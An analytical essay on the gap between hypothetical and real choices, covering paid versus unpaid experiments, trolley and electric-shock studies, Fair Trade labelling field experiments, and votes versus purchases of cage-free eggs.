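Survey researchers usually cannot make the choice real, so they rely on scripts and follow-up questions. Laboratory economists usually can, and by the end of the 1950s most of them paid participants according to what they chose. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann wrote that economists who didn't could count on not getting published. *Experimental methods* quotes this remark before arguing that payment is sometimes useless or harmful. Small payments can weaken people's own motivation, and large ones can make them perform worse under pressure.

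Paying participants is also expensive, which keeps out researchers with little funding. Economists are therefore very interested in several recent studies in which paid and unpaid participants made similar choices on average.

### Average choices about risk, patience and giving

Older evidence pointed the other way. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed experiments with and without payment. By Fitzgerald's count, 36 of them compared hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 the stakes shifted the typical value of at least one outcome. That standard is easy to meet, since a study with many outcomes has many chances to find a difference. But the review covered many kinds of task, so the result was not limited to shopping.

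The recent studies cover a narrower set of choices. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2022) pooled experiments on discount rates, which measure how much extra money people want for waiting, and found no significant difference between paid and hypothetical experiments. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023) found the same for patience when they varied payment in their own experiments. Hackethal and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in how many risky options people picked from a list of gambles. Enke and colleagues (2023) studied reasoning problems, including the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that seems obvious is wrong. People gave about as many correct answers without payment as with it.

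Researchers usually study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with a stranger. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people split £1 online. They paid everyone in one group, a tenth of the people in another and nobody in the third. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, although the hypothetical gifts varied less. With only £1 at stake, the paid participants may have felt nearly as free to be generous as the unpaid ones.

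In an earlier experiment on risk, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) used an equivalence test, a test of whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin. This makes their result more convincing than a finding of no significant difference. The discount-rate result is weaker because Matousek and colleagues compared experiments that different researchers had run on different people.

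Choices made for a real £1 may also be a poor guide to choices made for a real £1,000. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, raised the stakes in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Higher stakes made people violate the theory more often, contrary to the common belief that people choose more carefully when more money is at stake.

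### Fitzgerald's objection

Fitzgerald argues that even if these averages are right and payment makes no difference to how much people give or how patient they are, most experimenters would still have to pay participants, because most want to know what changes an outcome, not its average level.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether seeing a photograph of the recipient makes people more generous. She shows the photograph to half of her participants, and within each half she makes the stakes real for some and hypothetical for others. The table gives invented figures for the average share of the money each group gives away.

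| | No photograph | Photograph | Average | Effect of photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | 20% | 30% | 25% | +10 points |
| Hypothetical stakes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The photograph raises giving by half when the money is real but has no effect when it is hypothetical. The usual test would still find no hypothetical bias, because average giving is the same in both conditions.

Fitzgerald's model describes all four groups with one equation:

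Y = a + bD + cS + d(D×S)

The share given is Y = a + bD + cS + dDS, where D is 1 for people who see the photograph and 0 for everyone else, and S is 1 for hypothetical stakes and 0 for real ones. Here a = 20, b = 10, c = 5 and d = −10. The photograph's effect is b = 10 under real stakes and b + d = 0 under hypothetical stakes, so d is the bias in the treatment effect. The average effect of hypothetical stakes is c + *p*d, where *p* is the share of people who see the photograph. If half of them see it, the average effect is 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

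Researchers who vary only the stakes have no other treatment, D, so they cannot estimate d, the hypothetical bias in a treatment's effect, with any sample size. Even for a single outcome, one estimate of d would not be enough, because the bias may be quite different for a photograph than for a tax.

Hypothetical stakes could also change the difference between groups without changing the average choice. Fitzgerald cites a study that used hypothetical gambles to compare doctors with students, partly on the ground that payment does not alter average choices about risk. If hypothetical stakes make students bolder and doctors more cautious, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

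### Three reanalyses

Fitzgerald looked for experiments with public data that had varied both the stakes and another factor, and found three. The table gives his estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Experiment | Treatment | Average effect of hypothetical stakes | Bias in the treatment effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting €5 with a stranger | Money starts in the giver's envelope, not the stranger's | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
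| Buying strawberry yoghurt | Virtual-reality shop | +18.2 points (4.0) | +4.9 points (8.0) |
| Estimating a number from 0 to 100 | One extra point in an arbitrary number seen first | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 points (0.07) |

In the first experiment, by Ceccato and colleagues, people gave away more when the money was hypothetical, but hypothetical stakes lowered the effect of starting with the money in their own envelope. If the two starting positions were equally common, the estimates imply that hypothetical stakes raised giving by about 14 points when the money started with the stranger and by less than 5 when it started with the giver, so no single correction for hypothetical generosity would suit both.

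The other two results are less striking. In Fang and colleagues' yoghurt experiment, d was about a quarter of the average effect, but the two did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The third experiment, by Enke and colleagues, tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Fitzgerald reports that d was 99.7 percent smaller than the average effect but acknowledges that the units partly explain this, since one figure is for a switch from real to hypothetical stakes and the other for a single point on a hundred-point scale. Everyone also answered the hypothetical question first, so practice may account for some of the average effect.

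None of the three estimates of d differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, though the first comes close. We therefore still know little about whether hypothetical stakes usually distort treatment effects. In an experiment with four equal groups, the standard error of d is about twice that of the average effect, as the first two rows of the table show, so measuring d as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as many people.

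A larger study of vaccination provides firmer evidence that an incentive can have opposite effects on stated and actual choices. Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024) found that people who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so. But offering a donation as an incentive significantly lowered the share of people who said they would get vaccinated and significantly raised the share who did, so a health official who tested the incentive by survey would have dropped a policy that worked.

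Another traditional reason for paying participants is that payment should make them more careful and their answers less erratic. In the yoghurt data, purchases varied less under hypothetical stakes, with a standard deviation 16 points lower, and Fitzgerald counts this as evidence against the tradition. But the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the share of people who say yes. A rise in that share from 73 to 91 percent would lower the standard deviation by about 16 points even if nobody became more careful.

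Fitzgerald concludes that economists should keep real stakes, and suggests cutting the cost by paying only a few randomly selected participants, or for only a few randomly selected choices, as long as everyone knows this beforehand. That is sensible, but his argument also implies that small payments have limits. If the effect of a photograph can differ between £0 and £1, it can also differ between £1 and the sums people give in ordinary life. Bernheim and colleagues (2021) instead combine hypothetical evaluations with data on real choices to estimate treatment effects, including those of untried policies.

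### Money against another person's pain

Most of these experiments put little at stake, but FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) raised the stakes in *What we say and what we do*. Each participant in Cambridge received a £20 note and made 20 decisions, each time choosing whether to spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person. Spending the full pound cancelled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant could take home up to £200.

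Participants met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and watched the person's hand on a screen after each decision. The person was working with the researchers, and the films were recordings of earlier shocks. The money was therefore real, but the harm was not, although participants believed it was.

Twenty people did this task. Another 26 read a short description of it and said whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to prevent the shocks.

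| | Real task | Written scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 26 |
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £12.52 | £1.53 |
| Kept some of the money | 100% | 7% |

The researchers had also described both versions to 88 other people and asked how the results would differ. Of these, 74 percent expected participants to cause less harm when the shocks were real, but participants actually caused more.

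Participants might have kept the money because they suspected that the shocks were fake. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who believed most firmly in the shocks still kept £11.75 on average.

The two groups differed in more than the stakes. The hypothetical group made a single choice after reading a paragraph, while the real group made 20 graded choices in a laboratory. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tested three more hypothetical versions: a longer written description, a computer version with all 20 decisions, and a "near-real" version in which participants also met the other person and felt the sample shock. People kept significantly more money with each successive version. In the near-real version, they kept about as much as in the real one, even though they knew that both the money and the shocks were imaginary.

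The near-real version came closest to changing only the consequences, and by that comparison hypothetical bias was close to zero. Most of the £11 gap came from how the researchers presented the choice. But only 15 people did the near-real version, so a gap of about £3 in either direction could have gone unnoticed. They also saw a blank blue screen where the real group saw a hand jerk, which may have made it easier to keep the money. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* describes a related experiment in a brain scanner, in which people kept an average of £15.77 when they saw only the victim's hand and £11.55 when they also saw the face.

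FeldmanHall and colleagues tested different people in each version, so their data cannot show whether those who gave the kindest answers would also have acted most kindly.

### Five mice or one

Psychologists have long studied moral judgement with the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had people face a version of it in person. Students at Ghent University entered a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock.

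Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not press the button before the timer ran out. Of 83 others who only read about the situation, 34 percent said they would not press it (p = 0.017). As in the Cambridge experiment, more people were willing to cause harm when the choice seemed real. But the harm here spared other victims, whereas in Cambridge it benefited the participants, so the two results support quite different conclusions about people's character.

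When the researchers asked afterwards, the students said they had been, on average, 55 percent sure that no shocks would come. By then they had seen that nothing happened, which may have raised the figure. Most also reported feeling very uncomfortable, and the results were similar without the most sceptical students. Still, for many of them the choice seems to have been somewhere between real and hypothetical.

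One to two weeks before the session, the 192 students had also read ten dilemmas and rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was to sacrifice one victim for several. Bostyn and colleagues used these ratings to test whether judgements predicted individual acts. Each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14 in the group that only read about the mice, but by a statistically insignificant 1.35 among those who faced the cages; only the first effect was significant. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". However, students who found sacrifice more acceptable pressed the button faster, doubted their decision less and felt less discomfort.

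Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this and said that their study had been far too small for that test, but maintained that the real-life group was large enough to reveal a link as strong as the one in the other group. But their published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life multiplier, which does not rule out the other group's 2.14. The experiment therefore does not settle whether judgements predict acts less well than they predict other judgements.

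Other critics questioned the experiment's purpose. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that trolley problems are tools for studying the mental processes that people share, and need not predict what a particular person will do. They can help explain, for example, why most people react differently to pulling a lever and pushing a man off a bridge. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended hypothetical dilemmas, arguing that few people ever face such a choice but many judge those who do, and that a written dilemma can show how they judge.

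Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already made such comparisons, including in an experiment where participants' choices determined how charitable meals were distributed among children on another continent. They also objected to the deception over the shocks because it may teach participants to doubt future experiments. Bostyn and Roets replied that taking away part of a donation differs from hurting a victim in the same room, and that this may explain why the findings partly disagree.

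### Later dilemmas with real consequences

Bostyn and other colleagues have since repeated the test with people and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third. They had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time the answers predicted their choices. The link was moderate according to the abstract of a later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, and "only very modest" according to Bostyn in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

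After watching the shocks, participants faced the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help the researchers predict the second. This can be true even though most people chose the same way twice. If about four-fifths of people took the more popular option each time, two unrelated choices would still match for about two-thirds of them. If a person's previous act doesn't predict their next one, a questionnaire probably won't predict it well either. But the second choice was not quite the same as the first, because some of the possible victims had already been shocked.

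In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems about human lives four to five years earlier. They now decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, knowing that some of their decisions would count. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were significantly more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Those who had failed to pull the lever when it would have saved more people were also more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be destroyed. The evidence of consistency was weaker for people who had actively made the outcome worse in the earlier study.

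The characteristics of the people who made these choices were less stable across the two studies. People with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test were less likely to minimise deaths consistently in the hypothetical study, but more likely to minimise losses when real bonuses were at stake. Fitzgerald warned of this kind of reversal, although the studies also differed in whether the choices involved lives or money.

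Given these later studies, hypothetical moral judgements are probably related to acts, though the link seems weak. The mice experiment was probably too small to detect it.

### Datasets of moral dilemmas

Bostyn and colleagues note that trolley problems have become relevant to artificial intelligence, for instance in deciding how a self-driving car should act when it cannot avoid all harm. A developer might train a system on thousands of people's answers to such dilemmas to predict what people would do. The mice experiment suggests that this system would predict about twice as many refusals to act as actually occur. A general correction would not fix this, because nobody knows how the gap varies from one dilemma to another.

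Large datasets of this kind usually vary details, such as the number of victims or how close the person choosing stands to them, to estimate how much each one matters. In Fitzgerald's terms, the answers give b + d, where b is the effect on real choices. For closeness, there is some evidence from both hypothetical and real choices. In written dilemmas, most people who would divert a trolley with a switch refuse to push a man in front of it. In the experiment with human shocks, some participants had to walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder, while others could act from a distance, and this made no significant difference to what they chose. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much milder than a fatal push, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to assume that d is zero.

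A developer may want a system that follows people's moral judgements rather than one that predicts their behaviour. For that purpose, real choices are not obviously better data than hypothetical ones. All 20 people in the Cambridge laboratory kept money that they could have spent to spare someone pain, and few of those who read the scenario thought they would do the same. Richer descriptions made people more willing to keep the money, which brought their answers closer to what people did in the laboratory. That makes the answers more useful for forecasting behaviour, but not for teaching a system that hurting people for money is wrong.

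## Ethical goods: surveys, shop sales and the votes on cage-free eggs

Most people tell researchers they would pay more for goods made without mistreating workers or animals, yet these goods usually have small market shares. Marketing researchers call this the ethical purchasing gap, the attitude-behaviour gap or the words-deeds gap.

In surveys, large majorities say they would pay more for ethical goods. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, cite a 1999 American survey in which 76 percent of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it were certified as not made in a sweatshop. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, whose growers receive a guaranteed minimum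 price. More than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. But in 2011, Americans spent an average of less than $5 each on Fair Trade goods of all kinds.

### Attitudes and market shares

In *Lost in Translation*, Carrington, Neville and Whitwell cite a 2005 report according to which 30 percent of British consumers intended to buy ethical products and only 3 percent did. If the 3 percent is a share of sales, as the figures in such comparisons often are, the gap doesn't show that nine out of ten people who intended to buy ethical products failed to do so. Suppose 30 of 100 shoppers mean to buy Fair Trade coffee now and then, and each does so one time in ten. Fair Trade coffee will have 3 percent of the market even though every shopper has done what she intended. Market shares also depend on what counts as ethical. Carrington and colleagues cite another estimate that puts ethical products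 at 8 percent of British food and drink sales.

A better test would record people's intentions and then what the same people bought. Few studies of ethical shopping have measured both. *Intending To Be Ethical* (Shaw, Shiu and colleagues, 2007), for example, examined how 794 consumers formed an intention to avoid sweatshop clothing. A two-stage survey on the same subject also asked about behaviour and found a large gap between what people intended and what they reported doing. Only 262 of the 894 people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second, although the two groups had given similar answers about their attitudes and intentions. Shoppers also rarely know which factory made a shirt, so some may have bought sweatshop clothing without realising it.

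Self-reported purchases can also hide the gap between what people say and what they do, because someone who exaggerates her intentions to look good may exaggerate her purchases for the same reason. Two experiments avoided this problem by using sales records.

### Towels and candles in New York

Hiscox and Smyth worked with ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive Manhattan shop known for supporting social causes. Between June and October 2005, they placed signs marked "Fair and Square" beside one of two competing brands of candles and one of two competing brands of towels. The signs said that workers had made the goods under fair conditions in a safe and healthy workplace. All four brands had confirmed that they met these standards, so the claim was also true of the unlabelled goods.

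The shop first added the signs at the usual prices, then raised the prices of the labelled goods by 10 percent and later by 20 percent, and finally removed the signs and restored the old prices. Each phase lasted four weeks. The table shows average weekly sales of the labelled brands and their share of the two brands' combined sales.

| Phase | Candles | Share | Towels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
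| No label | $162 | 53% | $609 | 29% |
| Label, usual price | $247 | 54% | $500 | 30% |
| Label, price up 10% | $137 | 57% | $587 | 42% |
| Label, price up 20% | $214 | 61% | $481 | 46% |
| No label, usual price | $210 | 52% | $499 | 31% |

The labelled brands gained most when they cost more, the opposite of what one would expect if shoppers merely liked the idea of fair labour. But weekly sales of the labelled towels were lower in every labelled phase than before the experiment, and their share rose only because sales of the other brand fell much further, from $1,516 to $559 a week. Shoppers may have turned away from towels without a label, or the other brand may have sold poorly in those two months for some other reason.

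Hiscox and Smyth compared these weeks with about a year of earlier sales for candles and nearly two years for towels, to allow for seasons and trends. They estimated that the label alone raised sales by about 10 percent, but the estimate was not statistically significant for either product. With the label and a 10 percent higher price, sales rose by 16 percent for candles and 34 percent for towels. With a 20 percent higher price, they rose by 26 percent for candles and 32 percent for towels. Nearly all of the effects at the higher prices were significant.

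These increases are in dollars, so they partly reflect the higher prices. At a price 20 percent higher, a 26 percent rise in revenue means only about 5 percent more candles sold, and a 32 percent rise means about 10 percent more towels. Rounding made some price rises larger than planned (a $5 candle, for instance, cost $6 in both phases), so the number of candles sold may have hardly changed. Even that would be notable, because shops normally sell less when they raise prices.

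Hiscox and Smyth suggest that a higher price made the label more believable, since people expect fair wages to cost money. Shoppers may instead have thought the higher price meant better towels. The shop did not raise the price of any unlabelled brand, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also had no neutral sign for comparison, and any attractive sign might have drawn people to the shelf.

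Hiscox and Smyth describe an earlier experiment in which Howard Kimeldorf and colleagues sold two groups of identical athletic socks in a Michigan department store, one labelled as made under "Good Working Conditions". At equal prices, only 43 percent of buyers chose the labelled socks, fewer than if they had picked at random. When the labelled socks cost more, about a quarter still chose them. Many buyers at equal prices presumably didn't notice the label or didn't care about it, but a minority was apparently willing to pay more for it.

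### Fair Trade coffee in 26 supermarkets

Hainmueller and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2008 and 2009 in 26 New England stores of a large grocery chain. They used the two best-selling bulk-bin coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. Both were already Fair Trade certified, but the chain had barely advertised this and charged nothing extra for it.

In the first experiment, some stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and the others used a placebo label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's name, in case any label would attract attention. The researchers matched the stores in pairs and chose at random which store in each pair would start with the Fair Trade label. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. The researchers could therefore compare each store's sales under both labels, and a general rise or fall in coffee sales would affect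 both conditions equally.

Sales of the two coffees were about 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label than with the placebo. The increase was about 13 percent for the blend and 8 percent for the French Roast, though the French Roast result was only marginally significant. The placebo does not seem to have discouraged buyers, since sales in stores that started with it stayed about the same as in the weeks before the experiment.

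In the second experiment, every store displayed a Fair Trade label, and half the stores at a time charged a dollar more for both coffees. Their labels read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" At the higher price, sales of the blend fell by about 30 percent. Sales of the French Roast were 2 percent higher, with a wide margin of error.

Economists express such results as a price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1 percent change in price. In the chain's earlier records, when neither coffee had a prominent Fair Trade label, both had elasticities of around −4. The dollar increase raised the French Roast's price by about 8 percent, which should have cut its sales by about a third at that elasticity. The experiment's estimate for French Roast was +0.28, with a 90 percent interval from −1.55 to 2.12. Even the lower end implies a fall of only about 13 percent. The estimate for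 the blend was −3.3, close to its usual value.

Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that buyers of the French Roast were willing to pay 8 percent more for Fair Trade and that buyers of the blend were not. The conclusion about the blend is well supported. Before its price changed, the blend was one of only two coffees at $10.99, and many of its buyers probably wanted a cheap coffee whatever the label. Sales of the other $10.99 coffee rose by an estimated 16 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

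The conclusion about the French Roast is less certain because no store raised its price without mentioning Fair Trade. The earlier elasticities come from week-long sales that cut the price of one coffee by a dollar. Discounts attract bargain hunters who normally buy something else, so these sales may reveal little about how many regular customers would leave if the price rose. The researchers acknowledge that they had to compare a price rise with price cuts, but point out that the French Roast had responded to discounts much as the other coffees had.

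These results are hard to compare with the survey of coffee buyers, because the survey covered coffees that differed only in certification. In the shop, someone who liked the Mexican coffee had to switch to a different roast to get the label. Three-quarters of the buyers surveyed said they would pay 50 cents extra for Fair Trade, but adding the label at no extra charge raised sales of the two coffees by 10 percent, which took them from about 18 percent of bulk coffee sales to about 19 percent. This small rise is compatible with widespread mild support for Fair Trade, but not with most shoppers putting it ahead of taste.

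After the price rose by a dollar, combined sales of the two coffees fell by about 17 percent, so most purchases continued. That seems to agree with the survey, in which more than half of buyers said they would pay the extra dollar. But these customers had already chosen the two coffees, many of them for the flavour, and the stores kept no records of individual customers to show which of them were paying for flavour and which for ethical reasons.

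The stores' customers were also unusually familiar with the Fair Trade label. The researchers questioned about 450 of them, and 90 percent could say what it stood for. In two national surveys from 2006 and 2007, only 23 and 39 percent of people recognised it. The label would probably have had less effect in an ordinary supermarket, although the experiments took place during a deep recession, which may have made these shoppers more careful with money than usual.

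Surveys may be better at predicting which labels matter than how many people will pay. Ravi and Teitelbaum used choice experiments to study demand for ethical clothing, and they report in *Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes?* that many of their results match those of earlier field experiments.

### Why stated support is higher than sales

One explanation is social desirability bias. People may feel ashamed to say no to fair wages, and saying yes in a survey commits them to nothing. Pat Auger and Timothy Devinney argued in 2007 that this bias inflates the ethical intentions people report in questionnaires, particularly when the questions don't force trade-offs. In the Alaska oil-spill survey, hiding people's votes from the interviewer made no detectable difference, but a secret ballot doesn't remove people's wish to think well of themselves.

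Berberyan, Jastram and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Without Action*, tried to reduce the problem in a 2019 survey of 1,000 Germans about clothing. Respondents saw ten sets of four features and picked the most and least important in each, so they could not call everything important. Some features were ethical, such as the absence of child labour, and others were ordinary, such as a low price or a fashionable look. Even so, 728 people chose ethical features as most important more often than as least important, and 429 of them (59 percent) reported no ethical purchases.

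If easy agreement were the whole explanation, forcing people to choose should have left far fewer with ethical attitudes. But ranking child labour above fashion on a form still requires no sacrifice, and few people would want to do the reverse. The survey's threshold for an ethical attitude was also low, at 1 on a scale from −10 to 10. However, people who reported no ethical purchases averaged 6.9, not far below the 7.5 average of those who did buy ethically.

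Carrington and colleagues think many people sincerely intend to shop ethically but don't follow through when they buy. Over nine months, they interviewed 13 people with varying degrees of interest in ethical shopping, read their shopping diaries and went to the shops with them. Each person cared about many issues but had built only one or two at a time into their routine. One woman, whose main concern was organic farming, had looked up the nearby organic shops and worked out how to reach each one after work or at weekends. Once she had a plan, buying organic food took little thought.

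People seldom made plans for concerns that mattered less to them. They compared labels, prices and ingredients at the shelf, and often gave up. One woman bought clothes that she believed came from a sweatshop "because it was cheap". Some avoided forming a habit because it would help one of their causes at the expense of another, or because they had tried the ethical product and disliked it.

This would explain how a person can honestly say in a survey that she cares about ten issues and then act on two. The researchers chose thirteen people for their variety, a sample that cannot establish how much of the overall gap comes from such obstacles but does show that a gap need not mean insincerity. One woman felt "terrible regret" about her iPhone after reading about its manufacturer, which suggests that her concern was sincere.

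Shoppers usually blame the gap on price, poor availability or a lack of information. Berberyan and colleagues tested these reasons by comparing the 429 people who reported no ethical purchases with the 299 who did buy ethically. Both groups found ethical clothing about equally expensive, hard to find, inconvenient and poorly explained. Those who didn't buy it were more likely to see no personal benefit in it and felt less social pressure to buy it. Berberyan and colleagues conclude that price and availability don't increase the likelihood of a gap.

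That conclusion goes too far if it means that prices don't matter. An obstacle that everyone faces cannot explain why one person buys and another doesn't, but it can keep total sales low. For example, sales of the blend fell by almost a third when its price rose by a dollar. In the German survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to act on their attitudes, which suggests that the same price deterred some people more than others. The purchases were also self-reported, so some of the 299 may have bought less than they said.

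There is little direct evidence on how distrust of ethical claims affects sales. Only the shop vouched for the claim on the "Fair and Square" sign, and Hiscox and Smyth expected a label from an independent inspector to have a stronger effect. The Fair Trade label was independently backed and also raised sales by about 10 percent, but the goods, shops and study designs differed too much for the comparison to show whether independent backing matters.

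### Cage-free eggs in California

So far the comparison has been between what people say and what they buy. Votes are also actual choices, and Californians have voted on how farmers should treat hens.

In 2008 Californians approved Proposition 2, which set housing standards that ruled out the small hen cages then in common use. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that 63 percent of voters supported it at a time when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages. He and his colleagues call this the vote-buy gap. The gap persisted as Californians later approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens. NC State (2022) cites supermarket scanner data in which cage-free eggs made up only 14 percent of the state's egg consumption.

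Voters and shoppers are not quite the same people, since a vegan might vote for better housing without ever buying an egg. But WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs* cites industry research showing that 94 percent of American households buy eggs. Among 100 Californians, then, 6 would buy no eggs, and another 10 would buy only cage-free ones. If all 16 voted yes in 2008, another 47 yes votes must have come from the remaining 84, so more than half of the people who bought eggs from caged hens voted against the cages. This assumes that voters resembled the population as a whole, but they would have had to be very different to explain the gap between votes and purchases.

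Price explains much of what shoppers choose. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite scanner data from supermarkets across the country in which white cage-free eggs cost $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56 percent. Shoppers will buy cage-free eggs only if they value the difference at more than the premium. *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* (Lusk 2018), a survey of more than 2,000 American egg buyers, found that willingness to pay for cage-free eggs varied widely.

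But a ban would also make voters pay more, so price alone does not explain why they supported it. One possible reason is that a law helps far more hens than a single shopper can. A Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, which is roughly what one hen lays. If she switched to cage-free eggs at an extra $1 a dozen, she would pay $25 more a year to get about one hen out of a cage. A law covering all the eggs Californians eat would cost her the same $25 but change the housing of about 40 million hens. Suppose she values better housing at a ten-thousandth of a cent per hen. Better housing for 40 million hens is then worth $40 to her, while better housing for one hen is worth far less than the $25 it would cost. It is therefore consistent for her to buy the cheaper eggs and vote for the law.

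People may vote for cage-free eggs to express support for a good cause, since a single vote has almost no effect on their grocery bills. Shoppers may also not know what they are buying, and some may believe their ordinary eggs are cage-free.

### Voting on cookies

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested these explanations with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. If a group passed the ban, its members chose again from the remaining options.

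In the basic version, about 80 percent of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs then voted to ban it. Lusk points out in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that differences between voters and shoppers can't explain this, because the experiment compared each person's vote with her own purchase. Observed behaviour therefore supports opposite inferences about the same person, since her purchase suggests that she prefers the cheaper cookie and her vote suggests that she would rather nobody could buy it.

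Clearer information about the eggs narrowed the gap a little, but the share of people voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free cookie's share of purchases. This is compatible with as many as 80 percent of ordinary-cookie buyers voting for the ban, because that percentage counts only those buyers, while the gap is measured across all participants. If 75 of 100 participants buy the cage-free cookie and vote for the ban, and 20 of the 25 who buy the ordinary cookie (80 percent) also vote for it, the gap is only 20 points.

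To test the other two explanations, the researchers had some people vote in groups of about five and others in groups of about fifty. If people vote for a ban because it helps more animals than their own purchase does, they should be keener in a large group, where the ban covers more cookies. The same should be true if they vote to express a feeling, because a single vote is less likely to decide the result in a large group. But the gap was larger in the small groups.

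This is only weak evidence against both explanations. A cookie contains only a fraction of an egg, so even a ban for fifty people makes almost no difference to any hen. The calculation for California depends on multiplying a tiny concern by 40 million, which no laboratory can reproduce. A vote among fifty people is also not much like one among millions. Finally, the study was obviously about hens, which may have pushed participants towards voting yes in groups of any size.

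*Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis behind the paper, found no strong support for any of the explanations. Lusk falls back on the idea that people have different preferences in the two roles, thinking of the public when they vote and of themselves when they shop. As Lusk admits, this is not very satisfying, since it nearly restates the result. But it does imply that a survey should ask about the role it is meant to predict. "Would you support a ban on cages?" is a question about voting, so a yes from someone who buys ordinary eggs may accurately predict her vote.

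Egg producers have a practical reason to care about the difference. Lusk credits his colleague Glynn Tonsor with calling Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate, because voters required farmers to adopt a costlier method that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for. In the experiment, between 22 and 43 percent of the people who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it, depending on the version. Egg sales seem unlikely to fall that much, because eggs are harder to do without than a cookie in a laboratory. Still, some shoppers, including some who voted for Proposition 2, would presumably buy fewer eggs at the higher price.

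## Exercise and other intentions: how often people do what they intend

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, yet only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. The businesses had discriminated less than their answers suggested, whereas studies of ethical purchases usually find that people act less ethically than they say they will. LaPiere's findings later helped to prompt the goose-permit study.

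The study has serious flaws. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) repeats Ronald Dillehay's objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. If a clerk gave them a room and the owner later wrote the refusal, neither acted against their own words. Nearly half of the businesses never replied, and owners with strong views may have been the most likely to write back. The letter also asked about a whole group, whereas the staff had met one couple accompanied by an American academic.

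Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that psychologists have also misread LaPiere's purpose. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he wanted to warn that a questionnaire may fail to measure it. On that reading, he found a fault in questionnaires rather than a gap between attitudes and behaviour.

In a similar experiment in 2012, researchers emailed bed and breakfasts about a honeymoon booking, and men with a male partner got more refusals and unanswered emails than men with a female partner. When the researchers telephoned other bed and breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. This experiment had a similar weakness to the previous one, because the researchers emailed and telephoned different businesses and so could not show that any owner was inconsistent.

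### Measuring intentions

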